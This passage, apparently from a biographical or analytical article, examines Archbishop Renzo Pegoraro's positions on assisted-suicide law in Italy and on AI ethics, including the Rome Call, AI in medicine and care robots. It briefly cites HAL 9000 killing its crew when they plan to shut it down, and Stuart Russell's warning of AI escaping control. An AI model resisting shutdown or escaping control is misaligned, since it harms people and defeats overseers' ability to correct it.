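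This is the best of the objections, but it fits Italy less well than Lawler supposes. The Court has already exempted some helpers from punishment, so a national law wouldn't start from a complete ban. John Paul II's wording also covers a permissive bill that is awaiting a vote, but not obviously one that nobody has yet put forward, and Pegoraro spoke only of laws that Parliament might pass. Much would also depend on the law's text. A law that only wrote the Court's four conditions into the penal code would add little to what Italy already permits. One that turned assisted suicide into a service with committees and public staff would go further and be harder to call damage limitation. Pegoraro wants any law to stay within the Court's limits, but either kind of law could do that.

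*Samaritanus bonus*, the 2020 letter from the Vatican's doctrinal office on the care of the dying, makes his case harder. It calls euthanasia "an intrinsically evil act, in every situation or circumstance" and treats those who approve laws on euthanasia or assisted suicide as accomplices in a grave sin. Pegoraro's slides quote what the letter says about palliative care. To reconcile it with the "imperfect law", he would have to argue that a legislator who votes to limit harm doesn't "approve" the law in the sense the letter condemns. An article in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, an Italian Catholic news site, rejects this, arguing that a vote for a law approves every provision in it. Taken strictly, that would also condemn the vote John Paul II allowed for a more restrictive abortion law, because such a law still permits some abortions.

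Tommaso Scandroglio, an Italian philosopher, argued that the limits would not last. He thinks that once legislators accept the reason behind an unjust law, in this case that people may legitimately get help to kill themselves, they will be unable to refuse ever wider applications of it. He has a point, because if suffering and free choice justify the exception, it isn't obvious why a patient should also need to be on life support. Campaigners took that question to the Constitutional Court in 2024. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana reported that the Court kept the condition, then and in a later ruling, because it had to balance personal freedom against the protection of life. The limit has held so far because the exception rests on two principles, not only the one Scandroglio names. But in 2024 the Court also interpreted "life-sustaining treatment" broadly enough to include procedures that a family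 member can learn to carry out, which is the kind of widening he expects.

Pegoraro has not answered Scandroglio directly. Within days of the *Avvenire* interview he gave another to the *Corriere del Veneto*, which the Academy republished in full and which InfoVaticana's *Pegoraro insiste en legislar ante el avance de la eutanasia en Italia* (2026) summarises. He called the Veneto law a "wrong political signal" and proposed pressing the parties for a national law as a "third way" between doing nothing and legislating region by region. He wondered whether people worried more about assisted suicide or about waiting lists, and he distinguished stopping treatment a patient has refused from helping to cause death. He did not withdraw or narrow his "imperfect law" remark, and neither he nor the Academy seems to have done so since. The nearest thing to support from another theologian came in Famiglia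 Cristiana's *Suicidio assistito, la legge non basta*, where the Jesuit Carlo Casalone called for "a true ethical mediation" after the Veneto vote.

Other Church leaders have taken a harder tone. In July 2026 the Patriarch of Venice warned that lawmaking on the end of life must not become a loophole for assisted suicide (Patriarcato di Venezia, 2026). In September Pope Leo went to France, which had legalised assisted dying two months earlier. *Pope Leo voices alarm on assisted dying laws in France* (McElwee, 2026) reports that he told politicians there that the right to life is the foundation of every other right. *Pope Leo Condemns Assisted Suicide as Immoral* (Ertelt, 2026) reports that at Lourdes two days later he called assisted dying "false compassion" and said that a legislature's permission doesn't make an act moral. Pegoraro could agree with all of that, because his argument is about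 how to vote when every likely outcome is bad, but nothing Leo said encourages that argument.

### How Catholics read his appointment

In May 2025 most observers expected continuity, though some hoped that a new pope and a new president would mean a change of course. Pegoraro himself promised to keep to the "themes and methodology" of recent years. The Register took the appointment as a sign that Leo wanted to continue on Francis's path. Thomas Ward, a former member, was alarmed because he couldn't recall Pegoraro ever distancing himself from Paglia's statements. The Catholic Herald thought the choice was fairly routine and had probably been settled before Francis died, which would make it weak evidence of what Leo wants.

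The Herald also found members who welcomed him as a scientific improvement on Paglia. It described him as well respected in European bioethics, partly because he doesn't play up being a priest. On assisted suicide, his position in 2026 is close to Paglia's. *Suicidio assistito, la replica di Paglia è da sabbie mobili* (Scandroglio, 2023) quotes an April 2023 speech in which Paglia said that a "legal mediation" allowing assistance under the Court's conditions might be feasible. Pegoraro differs mainly in putting more weight on the danger of a worse law.

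### The programme since 2025

Apart from its projects on artificial intelligence, the Academy's work under Pegoraro follows the wider idea of bioethics. Its general assembly in February 2026 was devoted to health systems, one of his stated priorities. In March it launched "Scientists for Peace", an appeal to researchers to share knowledge across borders and work for reconciliation, starting with their own daily practice. The Holy See Press Office's *Scientists for Peace* (2026) announced the appeal on 11 March.

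In the May 2026 interview, Pegoraro described three smaller projects. One, on neuroscience, looks at the risk that people will use it to enhance or manipulate human beings. Another is about care just before and after birth, especially for premature babies and their mothers. The third is a working group on ethics and disability. None has abortion as its stated theme, but two concern lives that the Academy's founders particularly wanted to protect. When France passed its law in July, the chancellor, Andrea Ciucci, responded for the Academy by warning of a "throwaway culture" (InfoVaticana, *La Pontificia Academia para la Vida alerta de la «cultura del descarte»*, 2026).

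The next general assembly, in March 2027, is titled "Unseen Wounds: Mental suffering and care". Pegoraro discussed it with the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, as reported in Catholic Culture's *Pontifical Academy for Life to devote 2027 assembly to mental suffering*. He said that many adolescents feel inadequate in a society "that is constantly rushing", and that they have plenty of contacts without feeling welcomed or loved. He wants several disciplines to study the problem together before anyone proposes a remedy.

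## Artificial intelligence in medicine and the Rome Call

The Academy began working on artificial intelligence (AI) while Pegoraro was chancellor. It devoted its February 2020 general assembly to AI in ethics, law and health, and on the last day launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics ("the Rome Call"), a statement of principles for companies, governments and other institutions to sign. Pegoraro has since discussed AI mainly as a medical ethicist, focusing on how it affects patients and the people who care for them.

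### The Rome Call

Five people signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. *Convocatoria de Roma por la Ética de la IA* (Pegoraro and Curzel, 2023) lists them as Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the innovation minister Paola Pisano for the Italian government. Elisabetta Curzel worked in the press office of the RenAIssance Foundation, which promotes the Rome Call, so the paper is an insiders' account.

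Signatories promise to promote "algorethics", an ethics of algorithms. Pegoraro and Curzel take the word from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian, and say that its purpose is to give direction rather than to restrict. The website version, Rome Call's *The Call*, reduces it to six principles:

- **Transparency:** everyone must be able to understand AI systems.
- **Inclusion:** systems must not discriminate, because all human beings have equal dignity.
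- **Accountability:** someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.
- **Impartiality:** systems must not follow or create biases.
- **Reliability:** systems must work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

The Rome Call's wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The version that the sponsors signed, which appears in Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle". That is much weaker than requiring them to be understandable to everyone, a standard that hardly any modern system meets. The Rome Call also has no legal force.

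Paglia played the leading role in the Rome Call. Pegoraro and Curzel credit him and Francis with the idea, and Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 at Paglia's proposal. According to FAO, Microsoft said on the Call's first anniversary that it had joined "Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia and the Pontifical Academy for Life". Pegoraro edited the assembly's proceedings, *The Good Algorithm?*, with Paglia, but there is little evidence that Pegoraro shaped the text of the Rome Call.

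As president he has continued the project. The Academy and the foundation announced another signing in October 2025 (Holy See Press Office, *Other information*, 2025). The Academy has also invited papers for AI4Peace 2026, which it is organising with the UN's University for Peace and the Pontifical Lateran University.

### Fear of AI, and robots for older people

Pegoraro's most direct article on the subject is "Who is afraid of artificial intelligence?", which he wrote with Rouven Porz and Guy Widdershoven for the December 2023 newsletter of EACME (2023), a European ethics network. All three are past presidents of the network. They favor finding responsible ways of dealing with AI over stopping it.

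They expect AI to improve diagnosis and treatment, but they think people's greatest fear is losing control, because a machine might determine which treatment a patient gets, or AI "could wipe us out completely". They illustrate this with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which starts killing the crew when it learns that they want to get rid of it. They treat the fear as a guide to what people value, such as dignity, autonomy and care, and don't estimate how likely a real catastrophe is.

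Their proposals are mostly about hospitals. Future patients should help decide which factors a system considers when it calculates risks and benefits. Scientists, companies, health workers, patients' representatives and ethicists should work together from the start, which they call "ethics by design". A special ethics committee could examine the use of AI in diagnosis, treatment, research and the allocation of resources. They welcomed the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators had just agreed on, but thought that laws would achieve little unless engineers, professionals and patients understood the technology. They therefore wanted health workers to be trained from university onwards, much as Pegoraro had wanted ethics training during his years in Padua.

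These are sensible ways to introduce a diagnostic tool. They don't address the largest fear in the article, because a hospital committee could do nothing about a system that had escaped human control.

Pegoraro was one of eight authors of a November 2024 paper on socially assistive robots, machines that help people mainly by interacting with them. In *Christian anthropology‐based contributions to the ethics of socially assistive robots in care*, Gastmans, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2024) ask what beliefs about human nature can contribute to decisions about such robots in the care of older adults. They argue that nobody answers the ethical questions from a neutral position, because every answer depends partly on what one thinks a human being is, and that religious and secular people should therefore both take part in the debate. They draw seven considerations about human beings from the Bible,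 Catholic documents and recent research, and offer them as inspiration for developing and using the robots.

The 2023 article with Curzel describes ElliQ, an Israeli device that chats with older people, reminds them to take their medicine and lets relatives check on them remotely. Another company's system needs six cameras with sound recorders, plus facial recognition. Pegoraro and Curzel welcome technical help, because unpaid carers are becoming scarce and paid ones expensive, but they warn that it can make medicine impersonal. Their main complaint is that AI does each task so efficiently that it can break a patient's care into "mini-problems", each with its own app or sensor, until nobody attends to the whole person.

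They are less careful with the medical evidence. They repeat a claim that AI almost entirely eliminates false positives in breast cancer, which is far too strong. They also say that DeepMind, Google's AI company, matched the best specialists at reading eye scans while acquiring the records of 1.6 million patients without telling them. Those were separate projects, and the records were for an app that warned doctors about kidney injury, but the privacy complaint is still fair.

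### Data, technology companies and weapons

In July 2025, Catholic News Service asked Pegoraro to name the most urgent bioethical issue and the biggest AI issue. He said the crucial issues were the management, use and storage of data, and the aims of the "Big Companies". He said these companies' wealth is the data that people themselves put on the internet, and that technology can provide "terrible tools for control and manipulation". He thought the work of the European Union and the United Nations was not enough, and called for a worldwide public debate and a "grand coalition" for the respect of data.

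He didn't say which rules the coalition should seek. His article with Curzel shows why they would be hard to write. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but Pegoraro and Curzel doubt that this right can easily be applied to AI. Deleting a patient's file, for example, doesn't remove what a system has already learned from it. They also point out that companies sometimes deliberately confuse people with the information they need to give consent.

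He told the same interviewer that, with care robots, the needs of the sick person come first and technology "must not become an end in itself". He gave no example of a robot that doesn't meet this standard.

Pegoraro has said little on record about weapons. In May 2025, RNS reported that he opposed military applications of AI when speaking about the Rome Call. None of the six principles mentions weapons, and Microsoft and IBM sell technology to armed forces. Taken literally, his position would rule out even software that schedules supplies for an army hospital. The pope's position is narrower. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech of 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) demanded effective human control over the use of force and urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

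### The conference on AI and medicine

The Academy and the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations (FIAMC) organised the conference "AI and Medicine: The Challenge of Human Dignity" in Rome from 10 to 12 November 2025. The Holy See Press Office announced 26 speakers in *AI and Medicine, the challenge of Human Dignity* (2025). Pegoraro had presented the conference in July as a way to build on the Rome Call.

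The draft programme, Pontifical Academy for Life and FIAMC's *AI and Medicine* (2025), opened with talks on AI in practice: Vincenzo De Filippis on an Italian case study of AI in medical decisions, Tony Raj on fairer healthcare in India, and Shelby Kutty on predicting heart disease in North America. Laura Palazzani, who had worked with Pegoraro on the robots paper, spoke on the "human in the loop", the idea that a person should supervise what a system does. Other talks covered medical education and what dermatologists need before they can trust AI.

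In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025), the pope warned that people now treat machines as conversation partners and may lose sight of the faces around them. He wanted AI to improve both care and the relationships between patients and carers.

Pegoraro and the federation's president, Bernard Ars, signed a final statement, Pontifical Academy for Life and FIAMC's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025). Their main demand is that AI stay subordinate to the doctor's clinical reasoning. They warn doctors against being "hypnotized" by impressive results and handing over too much power to a machine. They also want doctors to:

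- understand and be able to explain how a system reached its recommendation;
- watch for bias caused by incomplete data;
- protect confidentiality and let patients choose freely whether to share their data;
- warn patients about using generative AI, such as chatbots, for psychological advice.

In their most practical passage, on liability, Pegoraro and Ars want to distinguish a doctor who misused the AI system from a hospital that set it up badly or a company that supplied a faulty product. They don't say how to divide the blame when all three contributed. If a hospital gives a doctor two minutes to check each recommendation, for instance, a missed error is partly the hospital's fault.

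The demand for explanations is harder to defend as it stands. Many of the most accurate systems reach results in ways that can't be faithfully explained, and doctors already prescribe drugs that trials show to be helpful, even though nobody fully understands how they work. Pegoraro and Ars could reply that a trial measures an average effect, while a doctor needs to know when the system is wrong about a particular patient. That is a good reason to prefer systems that can be explained, but not to refuse a better one that can't. Pegoraro and Ars say only that opaque systems "risk" undermining trust, so they may agree.

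Pegoraro told journalists after the conference that a patient is "a complex lived experience" and that personalising treatment "remains an irreplaceable medical skill" (Giribaldi, 2025, *Medical professionals gather in the Vatican to discuss AI and healthcare*). Otmar Kloiber, secretary general of the World Medical Association, said that AI can sometimes make treatment more personal, but he feared that it would become cheap care for people who can't afford a doctor. That may be the more pressing danger, because those patients would have nobody to supervise the AI.

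Asked about the Church's role, Pegoraro said it should find out how tools like ChatGPT work, and whether they are transparent and free of bias, before calling them good or bad. John Lane, the federation's vice president, wanted ethicists and clinicians involved before anyone designs a medical AI system, FIAMC reported.

### What AI "cannot decide on its own"

On 25 May 2026 Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". In his speech that day, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he said that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from a logic that makes it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death.

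That afternoon Pegoraro opened a conference at the Lateran Palace on AI, work and ageing populations, which the Academy had organised with the consultancy Deloitte. According to Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), he said that the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today". He added that AI could be "a precious aid" but "cannot decide on its own what is right, what is human", or what deserves protection, and that this responsibility "remains ours".

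Pegoraro's last sentence suggests that his claim is about who must answer for a decision. A hospital can't excuse a cruel policy by saying that the software recommended it. On this reading, his claim holds however capable AI becomes, and it is compatible with the 2023 article, where he and his colleagues wanted machines to "understand moral consequences and consider them". His claim could also be read as one about what machines can do. Leo makes such a claim in the encyclical, where he writes that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain and don't know from the inside what responsibility means. But a system can produce moral advice, some of it good, without any of that.

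Pegoraro's principle leaves open how much a person must do before the machine is no longer deciding "on its own". Suppose software ranks patients for the last intensive care bed and a tired doctor approves the list in ten seconds. The doctor has formally decided, but in practice the decision came from the people who chose what the software should count, perhaps years earlier and in another country. The principle doesn't specify how long the doctor must spend, when she may overrule the ranking, or what should happen if her changes lead to deaths. A fair procedure of the kind emphasized in his Padua chapter on rationing would be a natural next step, but he has not set one out for AI.

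The Academy also sits on the Vatican's new AI commission, which is made up of four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Cardinal Michael Czerny coordinates the commission for its first year. The Holy See announced it on 16 May, and it first met on 17 June, when participants recalled the Rome Call and discussed listing existing projects and drafting guidelines for the use of AI inside the Vatican (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). The commission mainly coordinates and advises, and it has no power over technology companies. Neither announcement names the Academy's representative.

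### Loss of control

Apart from the 2023 newsletter article, Pegoraro does not seem to have spoken publicly about humans losing control of AI or AI causing a catastrophe. But the Academy, which he leads, held a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said leading developers admit that building superhuman machines may well kill everyone. He wanted them to build systems that are guaranteed to stay under control instead. Pegoraro's statement was much milder, and neither endorsed nor disputed Russell's warning. He said the meeting was valuable because it brought different perspectives into dialogue, and asked how to keep AI "genuinely at the service of the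 human person".

Leo went further than Pegoraro, telling the participants that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control.

### Can voluntary principles work?

When the Rome Call was launched, Fortune (2020) expected critics to complain that it was vague and impractical and had no means of enforcement, and noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. It also reported that critics accused the Partnership on AI, another group to which Microsoft and IBM belonged, of using its influence to weaken government regulation. If they are right, a voluntary code can do harm, because companies can cite it to argue that they don't need a law.

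Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, made a sharp version of this complaint a week before the encyclical appeared. Speaking about codes in general, he told reporters that if the Church drew up an ethical code, technology giants would "manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it." Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026) reports that he wanted a change of heart instead. A change of heart is even harder to enforce than a code.

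Defenders can reply that nobody meant the Rome Call to replace the law. The text includes a call for "new forms of regulation", especially for facial recognition, as Catholic News Agency reported at the launch. Pegoraro and Curzel describe the Rome Call as a cultural movement that brings together people who would not otherwise talk about ethics. As evidence, they cite interest from universities and Stanford University's AI Index, which listed it among the previous year's five most topical subjects in AI ethics. Thirty-six universities later sent representatives to a summit on the Rome Call, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. This shows that it drew attention, but not that any company changed a product or gave up a contract because it had signed.

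Leo told the October meeting that many of the right principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions to put them into practice, with common standards, independent oversight and remedies for people harmed by AI. In *Report from the Vatican* (2026), Marcus, an AI researcher who attended, fully endorses the pope's points. Pegoraro's closest proposal is the "grand coalition" on data that he called for in 2025, but he has not said who would run it or what powers it would have.
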